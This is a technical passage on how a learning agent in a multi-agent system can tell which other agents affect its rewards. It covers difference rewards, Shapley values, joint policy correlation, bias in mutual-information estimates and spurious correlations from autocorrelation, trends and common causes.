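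FCQ-learning solved the problem but added about 80 states. Some of these were probably unnecessary, because a collision lowers the total reward from every state that leads to it, including many in which A need not act differently. In *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems* (2016), De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues report that FCQ-learning expands some states unnecessarily while the effect of a delayed reward is still spreading back through the Q-values.

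In one of their tasks, two agents had to pass through a tunnel and reach the goal in a set order. The agent that had to arrive second ended up with 57.6 states on average. When the designers added small rewards to guide it towards the right behaviour, it ended up with only 39.6, and the agents' average reward rose from 218 to 277. So about 18 of the states it had added were unnecessary, although some may have marked real influence that the agent no longer needed to track.

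### Adding a dependency only when it pays

Utile Coordination, which Kok, 't Hoen, Bakker and Vlassis introduced in 2005, does not require an estimate of what each agent would earn alone. The agents start by learning without coordination and keep statistics on the returns that follow different combinations of actions in each state. If choosing their actions jointly in a state would raise the expected return by a statistically significant amount, they add a dependency between them for that state. These dependencies form a coordination graph, whose links show which agents choose their actions jointly.

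With the two-man saw, choosing together raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1, which justifies a link. In the box task, both robots can learn to push without a link, so Utile Coordination would leave them separate even though they influence each other. Utile Coordination therefore tests whether an influence is worth acting on, which a learner can't determine by comparing its rewards with those it would earn alone.

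De Hauwere and colleagues point out that the method always requires each agent to know the complete joint state and the other agents' actions, and that it works only for teams with a common reward. An independent learner with its own reward could borrow the idea of requiring a significant gain, but not the whole method.

### Swapping partners between training runs

Instead of removing B, a researcher can replace it with a B from another training run. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this to measure what they call joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of independent learners several times under identical conditions, changing only the random seed. They then tested every player 1 with every player 2, and averaged the pair's combined reward over 100 episodes. If D is the average for partners that trained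 together and O is the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

loss = (D − O) / D

In laser tag, where agents earn points by hitting each other with a beam of light, the learners had adapted to the habits of one particular partner. On a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 71.7% on a larger map, where each agent saw a smaller share of the map.

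In two other games, the loss was close to zero even though the agents affected each other's rewards. In one, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations, so neither earns anything unless the other arrives. Swapping partners lowered the total by only 2.2%, presumably because every partner had learned to reach its destination. In the other game, agents collect apples, and the loss was 0.3%, although an apple that one agent takes is no longer available to the other.

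B determines A's reward in both the box task and the saw task, but only the saw task has two incompatible conventions. Every pair that learns the box task ends up pushing, so a swapped pair also moves the box and the loss is 0. With the saw, some pairs learn that the left robot pushes and the right one pulls, while others learn the reverse. If a swap puts a left robot that pushes with a right robot that also pushes, the saw doesn't move, both get nothing, and the loss is 100%.

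A loss clearly above zero shows that at least one agent affects the other. If neither did, each player would earn the same average reward with any partner, and swapping partners would leave the combined average unchanged. But the loss doesn't show which agent has the influence, and it also depends on how the agents trained. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of other policies, the loss on the larger laser-tag map fell from 71.7% to 15.0%, although the rules were the same and agents could still tag each other. Joint policy correlation measures overfitting to a partner, so a learner shouldn't use it to decide who affects its rewards.

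### Two helpers can hide each other

Removing one agent at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 for getting through a door, and B and C can each hold it open alone. The table compares this door with a heavier one that opens only if B and C both hold it.

| Who is there besides A | A's reward if one helper is enough | A's reward if both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
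| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

With the light door, A's reward stays at 1 if only B or only C is removed, so A would conclude that neither matters, yet its reward falls to 0 if both leave. With the heavy door, A loses the full reward if either one is removed, so the two measured effects add up to 2 although there is only 1 to gain. If A instead compares its reward alone with its reward with one helper, it detects both helpers at the light door and neither at the heavy one.

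Real helpers aren't perfectly reliable, so removing one usually has a small effect. If B and C each hold the light door 90% of the time, independently of each other, A gets through 99% of the time with both, 90% with one and never without them. A would need about 100 episodes with both helpers and 100 with only C to have an 80% chance of detecting B's effect at the 5% significance level. A few episodes without either helper would be enough to show that they matter together.

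CQ-learning could run into this problem too. With a two-sided test, A would notice that it earns more at the door than it did alone. But if C always holds the door, A gets through wherever B is, so A learns nothing by sorting its rewards by B's position. The same is true of sorting by C's position if B always holds the door. A would know that it has help but not which agent is providing it.

One solution is to test every group of helpers and average the results. In game theory, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could arrive. At the light door, the first helper to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. At the heavy door, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each helper gets a value of 0.5 in both tasks, and the values add up to the 1 that A gains. But the number of groups doubles with each added agent, from 32 groups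 with five other agents to more than a million with twenty.

The Q-value definition handles redundant helpers correctly because it covers every action C could take. If C let go of the light door, B's choice would decide whether A gets through, so B has reward influence even if C has never let go.

### Absence is not a different action

Removing B can affect A's rewards even when changing B's action does not, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the solo comparison detects the camera housing that blocks half of A's view, but adding B's configuration to A's state would be useless in that case.

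In the two-lamp example, the solo comparison does not detect B's influence, because A's rewards have the same distribution whether B or the random timer picks the lamp. But A would guess right every time if it could see B's choice first.

A difference from the solo baseline therefore gives A a reason to look for influence, but A still has to check whether its rewards vary with what B does. A also can't rule out B's influence just because it finds no difference from the baseline.

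### Difference rewards

Designers of cooperative teams have long used the same kind of comparison to decide how much credit each agent deserves. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied how to choose each member's payoff so that, by maximizing it, the members also serve the whole system. A common answer is the difference reward. In the form that *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives, agent i receives

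D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G(z) is the team's score in the situation z, including everyone's actions, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score the team would have had if agent i hadn't acted. The reward is positive if the agent improved the result and negative if it made things worse.

At the light door, B and C would both get a difference reward of 0. This is a reasonable reward, because one of them could do something more useful, but as a measure of influence it has the same flaw as removing one agent at a time.

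Some versions compare the agent's action with another action rather than with its absence. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) describes one that substitutes a fixed default action and another that averages over the actions the agent would normally take. Suppose only B is at the light door, holds it 90% of the time and is holding it now. If the default action is to let go, B's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If B's action is instead compared with its average behaviour, the reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The averaged version avoids an arbitrary choice of default but, like the social influence score, gives little credit for an action that an agent almost always takes.

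A learner could use the same formulas with its own reward in place of the team's score, changing B's action instead of its own. This would still measure only B's immediate effect on that reward. If B parked in a corridor ten steps ago, replacing B's current action doesn't undo the parking. COMA applies the averaged formula to Q-values, which include later effects. Castellini and colleagues argue that Q-values are harder to learn because the values an agent learns from keep changing during training.

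### When a system can't stop for a solo run

A working system can rarely remove all the other agents so that one can learn alone. A city won't switch off its other cameras to give camera A a solo baseline, and a router without neighbours has nowhere to forward packets. Even where a solo phase is possible, conditions may have changed by the time the other agents join. If camera A recorded its baseline at night and the other cameras were switched on during the day, heavier traffic could look like an effect of those cameras.

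Software agents are sometimes an exception, because a designer can easily run them again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a team of language models by scoring each joint attempt twice, once as it happened and once with one agent's contribution removed and the rest unchanged. That agent's credit is the difference between the two scores.

Researchers can also use matched runs to compare two kinds of behaviour by an agent that is present in every run. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared runs in which one language-model agent was instructed to influence a second agent with runs in which it was not. Most of the tests used 100 trials per condition, and the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. In the approval tasks, however, the baseline runs ended at the second agent's first decision, while the other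 runs could continue after a refusal, so part of the measured effect may come from the extra chances to approve.

Agents that can't repeat an episode can learn a model of the missing rewards. Castellini and colleagues train a neural network to predict the team's reward from the state and everyone's actions, then use it to estimate the reward for actions an agent didn't take. The network learns by ordinary prediction from past examples, so it avoids the shifting targets that make Q-values hard to learn. Colby and Curran found that agents learned faster and performed better when each used a local estimate of the team's score than when they used the global score directly.

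A could similarly use the times when no other agent was nearby to predict what it would earn alone. The prediction is less reliable in situations those times don't include. If A has never been in the doorway without B, it could mistake an error in its predicted reward there for an effect of B.

Agents could also withdraw occasionally. B could stop work in one episode out of twenty, chosen at random, and tell A when it does. Because the episodes are chosen at random, traffic and other outside conditions should be the same on average with and without B. Suppose A's reward per episode has a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's absence changes the average by 0.25. A would need about 32 withdrawals, or about 640 episodes, for an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% level. Testing five agents one after another would take about 3,200 episodes.

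When B withdraws, the team loses whatever B would have contributed. The designer also has to define what counts as withdrawal. A robot that switches off its motors in the corridor is still in the way, so A would be measuring the effect of an idle B rather than an absent one. The other agents may also adapt to B's absence. If C goes to the door whenever B is missing, A's rewards hardly change, and A could conclude that B never helped.

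## Why do small samples show influence where there is none?

Suppose camera A tests whether camera C, which stands apart, affects A's rewards. To isolate the effect of sample size, assume that C picks its direction at random and that the steps are independent. With unlimited data, the mutual information between C's direction and A's reward would be zero, but in a short record it usually isn't.

### Chance patterns count as dependence

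In an example record of 20 steps, C pointed north ten times and south ten times, and A earned a reward in ten steps. The estimated mutual information between C's direction and A's reward is zero only if exactly five of the rewards came while C pointed north.

| How the ten rewards split | Probability | Estimated mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 34% | 0 bits |
| 6 and 4 | 48% | 0.03 bits |
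| 7 and 3 | 16% | 0.12 bits |
| 8 and 2 | 2% | 0.28 bits |
| 9 and 1, or 10 and 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 or 1 bit |

Extra rewards raise the estimate whether they come while C points north or south. The errors can't cancel, so the average estimate is 0.039 bits. The impact scores that Pieroth and colleagues calculate from value functions are too high for the same reason.

Estimates of exactly zero influence become rarer in longer records. With 1,000 steps, 500 in each direction, and 500 rewards, the chance that the rewards split evenly between the two directions is about 5%. Often no possible split gives exactly zero. If a robot pushed in 7 of 15 steps and there were 4 rewards, exact independence would require 1.87 rewards during its pushes.

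The Pearson correlation has the same problem once A ignores its sign. Over 15 steps, an irrelevant agent's correlation with A's reward averages about 0.2 in absolute value.

### How large the excess is

The size of the excess follows from a standard result about entropy, which measures a variable's uncertainty as H = −Σ p log p. Mutual information is a combination of three entropies:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

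Entropies calculated from counts tend to be too low. Ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads, and any uneven split has less entropy than the coin. Paninski (2003) shows in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* that the average shortfall equals the average KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. For a variable with m possible values and a large number of samples N, this is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, a formula that dates back to Miller (1955). A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

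With r possible settings and c possible rewards, the table of combinations has rc cells, so the joint entropy H(X, Y) has the largest shortfall. It enters with a minus sign, which makes the mutual information too high:

excess = (rc − 1)/(2N) − (r − 1)/(2N) − (c − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N)

For the 20-step record this gives 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits, close to the exact average of 0.039.

The table has d = (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can still vary once the row and column totals are fixed. If the setting and the reward are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, and it has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. An irrelevant agent's estimate therefore has a mean of about d/(2N) and a standard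 deviation of about √(d/2)/N.

*On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (Marinescu and Balcau, 2025) notes that multiplying the mutual information estimate by 2N, where N is the number of samples, gives the likelihood-ratio statistic, which statisticians have long used to test tables of counts. In theory, this statistic has a mean of approximately 1 and a variance of approximately 2 for independent two-by-two tables. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) checked this by simulating 2,000 such tables at each of several sample sizes. The mean and variance were 1.05 and 2.10 with 50 samples, and 1.00 and 2.00 with 500.

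### The box and the pan angle

In the box task, B's action and A's reward each have two values, so d is 1. After 15 steps, a hypothetical robot with no influence has an average score of 1/30 nats, or about 0.05 bits. The true value for robot B is 0.311 bits, and by the chi-square approximation, the hypothetical robot would score at least that high about 1% of the time. That small chance fits the high success rate that Rudolph and colleagues found after 15 steps.

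The estimate for robot B has almost no excess. A never earns a reward while B pulls, so only three of the table's four cells are possible, and the shortfalls in the three entropy estimates cancel out. Paninski notes that impossible or very rare combinations can bring the excess down to zero or below, although people often assume that estimated mutual information is too high on average for every distribution. Here that helps A, because the excess raises the irrelevant robot's score but not the influential one's.

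The excess grows with the number of settings. Suppose camera C has 12 pan angles, A's reward has two values, and A has 100 samples. Then d is 11 and the average excess is 11/200 = 0.055 nats, or about 0.08 bits. A would need about 800 samples to reduce it to 0.01 bits. A reward with four possible values, such as the number of objects A observed, would triple the excess.

### The cost of conditioning

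Conditioning reveals influences that A would otherwise miss, but it also divides the record into smaller samples. In the saw task, the benefit outweighs the harm, because conditioning on A's own action raises B's true mutual information from 0 to 1 bit, while it doubles a hypothetical irrelevant robot's average score over 30 steps from only 0.024 to 0.048 bits.

The price is much higher with many buckets. Suppose A has 3,000 samples of C's 12 pan angles and a two-valued reward. Without conditioning, the excess is 11/6,000, or about 0.002 nats. Now A splits the record into 32 equal buckets and adds up the results, as Rudolph and colleagues did in the camera network. Each bucket has a thirty-second of the data and so 32 times the excess, and adding 32 buckets multiplies this by 32 again:

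32 × 11/(2 × 3,000/32) = 1,024 × 11/6,000 ≈ 1.9 nats

An irrelevant camera's score therefore rises about 1,024-fold. Averaging the buckets instead of adding them would give 0.059 nats, a 32-fold increase.

This inflation had little effect on the ranking in the published camera experiment. A was comparing two real cameras with the same settings and the same buckets, so both scores contained about the same excess. The random variation around that excess mattered more. In the 12-angle example, the standard deviation of an irrelevant camera's total is about 0.14 nats, so an influence of a few hundredths of a bit per bucket should be detectable.

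The inflation does matter if A compares scores calculated with different numbers of buckets, or compares them with a fixed threshold. A learner that followed Rudolph's advice and gradually increased the number of groups would eventually conclude that camera C matters if it used a fixed threshold of, say, 0.5 nats for the total. Finer conditioning would seem to have uncovered a hidden influence, although the only change was that each bucket had less data.

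### Where the approximation fails

The formula for the excess assumes that every cell of the table has a reasonable number of samples. Marinescu and Balcau report that the chi-square approximation is often poor when cells average fewer than five samples. Even the 32-bucket example falls below that threshold, because each bucket has about 94 samples for 24 cells, or about four per cell.

When rewards are rare, the formula can overstate the excess. Suppose A earned one reward in 100 steps, while C was pointing at an angle it used in 8 of those steps. The estimated mutual information is 0.037 bits, less than half the excess of 0.079 bits that the formula predicts. If A subtracted that excess, it would get −0.042 bits, but true mutual information is never negative.

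When cells are nearly empty, the formula can understate the excess. Suppose a bucket contains 12 steps, C used each of its 12 angles once, and A earned a reward in six of them. Each angle then appears with only one reward value, so the estimate is a full bit, the highest possible value. The formula gives an excess of only 0.66 bits, so subtracting it leaves 0.34 bits of apparent influence. With three cameras and 256 buckets, A's buckets would each hold about 12 steps after 3,000 steps.

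One proposed remedy, counting only the cells that contain samples, makes the estimate worse in this bucket. Only 12 of the 24 cells are occupied, so the general form of the correction, (occupied cells − r − c + 1)/(2N), comes to −1/24 nats, and subtracting it raises the estimate to 1.06 bits. A's record doesn't show whether a cell is empty because the combination is impossible, as in the box task, or because it hasn't happened yet.

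Repeating the experiment may not reveal the problem, because estimates from too little data can agree closely and still be wrong. One of Paninski's simulations uses a variable with 500 equally likely values, whose true entropy is 9.0 bits. An estimate from 100 samples can't exceed 6.6 bits. Paninski proves that if the number of possible values grows in proportion to the number of samples, the variation between estimates disappears as the data increase, but the error in the estimated entropy doesn't. Standard confidence intervals therefore greatly understate the error.

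### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to subtract the average excess. Bâ illustrates this with a constructed insurance portfolio of three driver age groups and four claim classes. Age and claims are weakly related, with a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats. With 100 policies, the average excess is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for up to 200 samples and considers the estimate acceptable with or without it from 500. But at 500 samples the excess is still 0.006 nats, more than half the true value, so whether it is negligible depends on how weak an influence the learner must detect.

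Subtracting the average leaves the spread unchanged. In Bâ's simulation with 100 samples, the correction reduced the mean of 2N times the estimate from 1.02 to 0.02, but the variance stayed at 2.05. About half of irrelevant agents, or somewhat fewer because the distribution is skewed, will still score above zero.

Bâ also recommends using the corrected estimate in independence tests to avoid false positives. The correction helps only if the learner would otherwise compare the raw estimate with a threshold that ignores the excess. A chi-square test's critical value already allows for the excess, and Bâ's derivation shows that subtracting d from both the statistic and the critical value does not change the decision.

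Alternatively, A can use the jackknife, which doesn't require counting possible cells. A recalculates the entropy N times, leaving out a different sample each time, and uses the change to estimate how far the original entropy is from its value with unlimited data. Like subtraction, the jackknife works well only when there are many more samples than cells. According to Paninski, when there are far too few samples, subtraction reduces the error in an entropy by only about half a nat and the jackknife by about one nat.

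Nearest-neighbour estimators don't use the table of counts. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (Holmes and Nemenman, 2019) reports that the best-known one, by Kraskov and colleagues, works in practice for a wide class of distributions, but that provably no estimator can be good for every distribution. The Kraskov estimator is also slow to detect influence between discrete values, as in the box and saw tasks.

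A can also reduce the excess by using fewer categories. If it merges C's 12 pan angles into four groups of three, d falls from 11 to 3, and the average excess with 100 samples falls from 0.08 to 0.02 bits. Merging categories can never increase the true mutual information, but it can hide influence that depends on differences within a group. A should choose the groups before looking at the rewards, because trying many groupings and keeping the one with the highest estimate would select for chance patterns.

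### Components with many settings look more influential

The excess grows with the number of settings, so an irrelevant component can have a higher estimate than an influential one. Suppose B's two-level zoom has a true mutual information of 0.05 bits with A's two-valued reward, and C's 12-angle pan has none. With 100 samples, the average estimate is about 0.06 bits for B's zoom and 0.08 bits for C's pan.

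Dividing each estimate by its maximum possible value doesn't solve this. A two-valued reward limits the mutual information to 1 bit for both components, so both estimates stay the same.

Subtracting the average excess helps, but the estimate for C's pan still varies more than the estimate for C's zoom, which is equally irrelevant. After the correction both average zero, yet the pan has about an 8% chance of scoring above 0.05 bits and the zoom only about 0.5%. If A looks at many components and picks the highest scores, most of the false detections will belong to components with many settings.

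Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, demonstrated this with simulated data. The task was to find the single variable that best predicted a label, choosing from ten variables with two values and ten with four. In one version the two-valued variables were truly more informative, but with few samples the bias-corrected mutual information often favoured a four-valued one. Steck proposed a score that puts both kinds on the same scale:

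standardized information = √(2N × estimate in nats) − √d

For an irrelevant component, this score has an average close to zero and a standard deviation of about 0.7, regardless of how many settings the component has. In the example above, B's zoom would score about 1.8, and C's pan would reach that level only about 0.6% of the time. Ranking by p-value has a similar effect, but in Steck's experiments the p-values of strong dependencies became too small for the software to distinguish.

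When the four-valued variables were instead more informative, Steck's score still ranked the two-valued ones higher if there were few samples. Steck considers this desirable because the score ranks the simpler explanation higher until there is enough data. For a learner, a real influence from a component with many settings therefore takes longer to reach the top of the ranking.

### Small groups of messages in language-model teams

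Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate influence from even smaller samples in *The Trace Is the State*, which studies teams of language models that work together by writing messages. Because the system records everything the agents read, the researchers can return to an earlier point, replace one message with an alternative, and let the rest of the team finish the task again. They define the message's influence as the mutual information between which alternative the team received and what the later agents wrote.

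The simplest version of their estimator uses only whether the team's final answer was correct. For n alternatives with C continuations in total, Chen and colleagues give the average excess as (n − 1)/(2C), which is the general formula for a two-valued outcome. They say that the estimate may be slightly too high but remains informative, because the influence on correctness can't exceed the influence on the full text.

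With four alternatives and four continuations of each, the formula gives 3/32, or 0.094 nats, but four continuations are too few for it to be accurate. If the team succeeds half the time whatever the message, the estimate's exact average is 0.12 nats, about 17% of the highest possible value. The lower-bound argument also fails in this case, because the true influence is zero at every level and the estimate is above zero.

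In training, the first agent's groups contained two alternatives with four continuations each. At the same success rate, an influence estimate from these groups would be 0.08 nats too high. With one continuation per alternative, the estimate would be useless, because each alternative would have only one success or failure, and any difference between alternatives would look like an effect of the messages.

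Chen and colleagues also report a version based on the team's final answer rather than its correctness. For 150 maths problems, each with four alternatives and four continuations per alternative, the average influence was 0.36 nats. They corrected each entropy estimate for its average shortfall, but the correction is unreliable with so few samples. Even if the message has no effect, the corrected estimate averages 0.04 nats when the team is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 0.24 nats when there are four equally likely answers.

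One answer probably dominates on many problems, which would make the excess smaller, so the 0.36 nats may well include real influence, though the average alone doesn't show how much. Chen and colleagues also used these estimates to split the problems into high-influence and low-influence halves. Since the excess grows with the variety of answers, some problems may be in the high half only because the team's answers varied more. The excess doesn't affect the paper's main method for assigning credit, because that method compares the average rewards that follow different messages and doesn't use mutual information.

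## Why can false influence persist when there is plenty of data?

Chance correlations fade as data accumulates, but only if each step adds independent evidence and nothing else links the other agent's behaviour to the learner's reward. Both conditions often fail. A learner keeps returning to the configurations with the highest estimated value, its behaviour changes steadily as it improves, and it may react to the same events as its neighbours. Each of these can make an irrelevant agent look influential even after a million steps.

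### Repeated configurations

Suppose camera C points either north or south and switches in only one step out of twenty. The correlation between its direction in one step and the next (its lag-1 correlation) is then 0.9. A's reward is equally persistent because objects pass in groups. If C happens to point north for 20 steps while a group passes A, the record gains 20 rewarded steps with C pointing north, but these are closer to one coincidence than to 20 separate ones.

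The effective sample size is the number of independent steps that would give an equally reliable correlation. For two unrelated series, each of whose correlation with its own past fades by a constant factor per step, the standard formula is

effective steps = n (1 − ρ_A ρ_C) / (1 + ρ_A ρ_C)

where n is the number of recorded steps and the two ρ values are the lag-1 correlations. With both at 0.9, their product is 0.81, and 10,000 steps count as about 1,050. The formula uses the product because two steps repeat the same coincidence only if both series have persisted in between. Steps that are k apart contribute a term of 0.81^k, and the terms add up to 1 + 2(0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 9.5. Dividing 10,000 by 9.5 gives about 1,050.

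A test that treated all 10,000 steps as independent would flag any correlation above about 0.02 or below about -0.02. But the correlation between C's direction and A's reward has a standard deviation of 0.031, so the test would flag C about 53% of the time instead of 5%. With 100,000 steps, the false correlations would be smaller, but the test's threshold would shrink by the same factor, so the false detection rate would stay at about 53%. The mutual information estimate is also too high, on average by about 9.5 times as much as the formula for independent samples predicts.

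*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on conversations with language models, adapts a more cautious version that Chelton introduced in 1983 for ocean temperatures. It uses the average lag-1 correlation instead of the product, which would leave only 526 effective steps in this example.

If C chose a new random direction at every step, ρ_C would be 0 and all 10,000 steps would count, however persistent A's rewards were, because only one of the two series has to be free of repetition.

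### Two agents that switch in step

In the example from Rudolph and colleagues, two agents always switch settings together, which is an extreme case of repetition. Agent C has no effect on agent A, but its setting matches A's reward perfectly. No statistic can show that C is irrelevant, because the data would be the same if C's setting determined A's reward.

In the following record, C misses one switch, between steps 4 and 5.

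| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's setting | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A's reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C's setting | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A's average reward is now 0.65 in both of C's settings, so the correlation is 0. A can also compare steps in which its own setting was the same. When A is in setting 1, it gets 0.5 whichever setting C is in, which shows that C makes no difference.

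The correlation is exactly 0 only because C missed the switch halfway through. If both agents then switched at every step until step 100, they would have matched in 4 steps and differed in 96, giving a correlation of −0.92. For the correlation to stay near 0, C has to keep missing switches at random. If it misses 1% of them, 10,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 100. The false correlation is then typically around 0.1, far below its original value of 1, but a test that assumes independent steps would still flag C about 84% of the time.

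### Shared trends

The formula for effective sample size assumes that both series fluctuate around fixed averages, but learners' behaviour often has a trend. Suppose A's chance of a reward rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 10,000 steps as A learns. Meanwhile C, in its own part of the square, learns to point north, and the share of steps in which it does so rises from 50% to 95%. A's average reward is then 0.53 when C points north and 0.42 when C points south, because most of C's south-pointing steps came early, when A was rewarded less often.

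The resulting correlation is 0.1, which is ten times the standard deviation for 10,000 independent steps. If both cameras learned ten times more slowly and the record were ten times longer, the correlation would still be 0.1 and the p-value would be smaller. A could reduce the correlation to about 0.001 by dividing the record into ten equal periods and comparing steps only within each period. This works for slow, steady trends, but not if both cameras change their behaviour suddenly within the same period.

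The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926, using the example of mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. They can also arise between series that drift without a steady trend, such as random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks doesn't approach zero as they get longer. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner showed in 2017 that its standard deviation is close to 0.5.

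Using a different dependency measure doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines the same effect in rank correlations, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines it in measures that can detect curved relations. The second paper also includes a test of how far an ordinary shuffling test departs from its intended error rate, using 300 simulated datasets with one walk shuffled 199 times in each. Shuffling destroys the drift, so the shuffled walks don't show how large a correlation two drifting series can have by chance. The shuffling test is valid when applied to the walks' individual steps, because those are independent.

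Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested several remedies for such correlations on simulated brain recordings. Each simulation had ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, and a behavioural variable unrelated to them. The variable either switched between two values in blocks or drifted like the neurons. A standard regression test found a significant relation between the neurons and the variable in all 1,000 simulations with each kind of variable.

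Cross-validation, which fits a model to one part of the data and tests it on another, didn't reliably prevent false positives. With separate blocks of consecutive trials for fitting and testing, they occurred in 54% of simulations with the switching variable and 92% with the drifting one. Fitting only on earlier trials and testing on later ones lowered the rates to 1% and 61%. A learner therefore can't rule out false influence just by checking that C's configuration still predicts A's reward in new data, because the drift that created the link may continue.

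Harris defines two series as correlated only if the relation holds across repetitions of the whole experiment. In the camera example, A could check whether its rewards match C's record from the same training run better than C's records from other runs. If A always improves and C always comes to point north, all the records will match about equally well, so A should attribute the link to the shared trend. Harris recommends at least five runs, whose records can be paired in 120 ways. Even then, a factor that varies between runs, such as traffic, can create a false link by changing both C's behaviour and A's rewards.

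### Common causes

Two agents can also seem linked because both respond to the same thing. Suppose it is rush hour in half of all steps. During rush hour, C points north 90% of the time and A earns a reward 80% of the time. In the other steps, the figures are 10% and 20%. A then earns a reward in 74% of the steps when C points north and 26% of the steps when C points south.

The mutual information is 0.17 bits, and more data only makes this estimate more precise. Conditioning on rush hour removes the false influence, because A's chance of a reward is 80% in rush-hour steps and 20% in other steps, wherever C points.

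In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found a false sign of communication between two agents. In each round, the agents saw a new payoff table, sent each other messages and then chose their actions. An agent's messages carried information about its own next action, which suggested that the agents had learned to communicate, but the messages and the action had a common cause inside that agent.

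To check this, Lowe and colleagues trained agents while replacing each message with a random one before it arrived. They also trained agents that used separate neural networks for messages and actions. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal messages | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
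| Random replacements | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In experiments by Lowe and colleagues, agents' messages were just as informative when no other agent could receive them. In the original design, the same network produced an agent's messages and actions. The network grouped payoff tables by the action the agent was about to take, so its messages reflected this grouping even without training to make them useful. When the researchers changed the messages received by agents that had trained with working communication, the listener's behaviour hardly changed in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

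The same problem can affect the components of a configuration. If B has learned to zoom in whenever it points north, B's zoom will be correlated with A's reward even if only B's pan matters. A can find the error by comparing different zoom settings at the same pan, but only if B sometimes points north without zooming in.

### Detection as the cameras explore less

Rudolph and colleagues measured how learning affects detection in the camera network with objects on all sides. The cameras used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. ε began at 1 and fell by about 10% every 10,000 steps until it reached 0.05. At each stage, Rudolph and colleagues used the latest 10,000 steps to check how often A ranked B, which influences it, above C, which doesn't. They ran the experiment ten times.

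For pan, the ranking was reliable until the share of random actions fell to about 66%. After that, some measures ranked the irrelevant camera above B in about 20% of runs. Mutual information for continuous values still ranked B first in every run for pan, although it had been the slowest measure in the box task. The ranking for tilt declined less, and only at lower levels of exploration. The ranking for zoom was much more sensitive and became unreliable.

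These results show that learning can spoil a test that works well with random behaviour. But 66% isn't a general requirement, because the amount of randomness needed depends on how strong the influence is and how long the record is. The 80% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only ten runs.

Even with ε at 1, the cameras' configurations weren't independent from step to step, because each action turned a camera by at most 30 degrees. If a camera can turn all the way round, and turns left, turns right or stays still with equal probability, the north–south component of its direction has a lag-1 correlation of 0.91. A camera that moves at random can therefore produce as much repetition as in the example where the effective sample fell from 10,000 steps to about 1,050.

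### Using random choices

Rudolph and colleagues suggest testing only the steps in which the agents explored, or discarding other steps until the share of random actions is high enough. With ε at 0.05, a camera explores in about 500 of 10,000 steps. To raise the share of random actions to 66%, A could keep those 500 steps and about 260 others. Collecting 10,000 usable steps would then take more than 130,000 steps of operation.

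Selecting exploratory steps isn't enough to rule out false influence when actions are relative, such as turning a camera from its current direction. A camera that usually points north still points roughly north after a random turn. The turn was random, but the resulting direction mostly reflects earlier choices, which may have a common cause with A's reward. A should therefore compare outcomes after different random turns from the same starting direction.

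Harris (2022), in *The martingale Z-test*, offers a more general solution for a series that a random process generates with known probabilities. The probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far. A simple statistic of this kind is

S = Σ (c_t − p_t) r_t

where c_t is 1 if B points north in step t and 0 if it doesn't, p_t is the probability with which B chose north, and r_t is A's reward. Suppose B points north with probability 0.95. The factor (c_t − p_t) is then 0.05 in 95% of cases and −0.95 in the other 5%, so it averages 0. If B's choice has no effect on A's reward, each term in the sum also averages 0, given everything that happened before. This remains true if both cameras' behaviour has a trend or both are reacting to the same car, because the car may affect the probability but not the random draw. A sum too far from 0 is therefore evidence that B's choice affected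 A's immediate reward.

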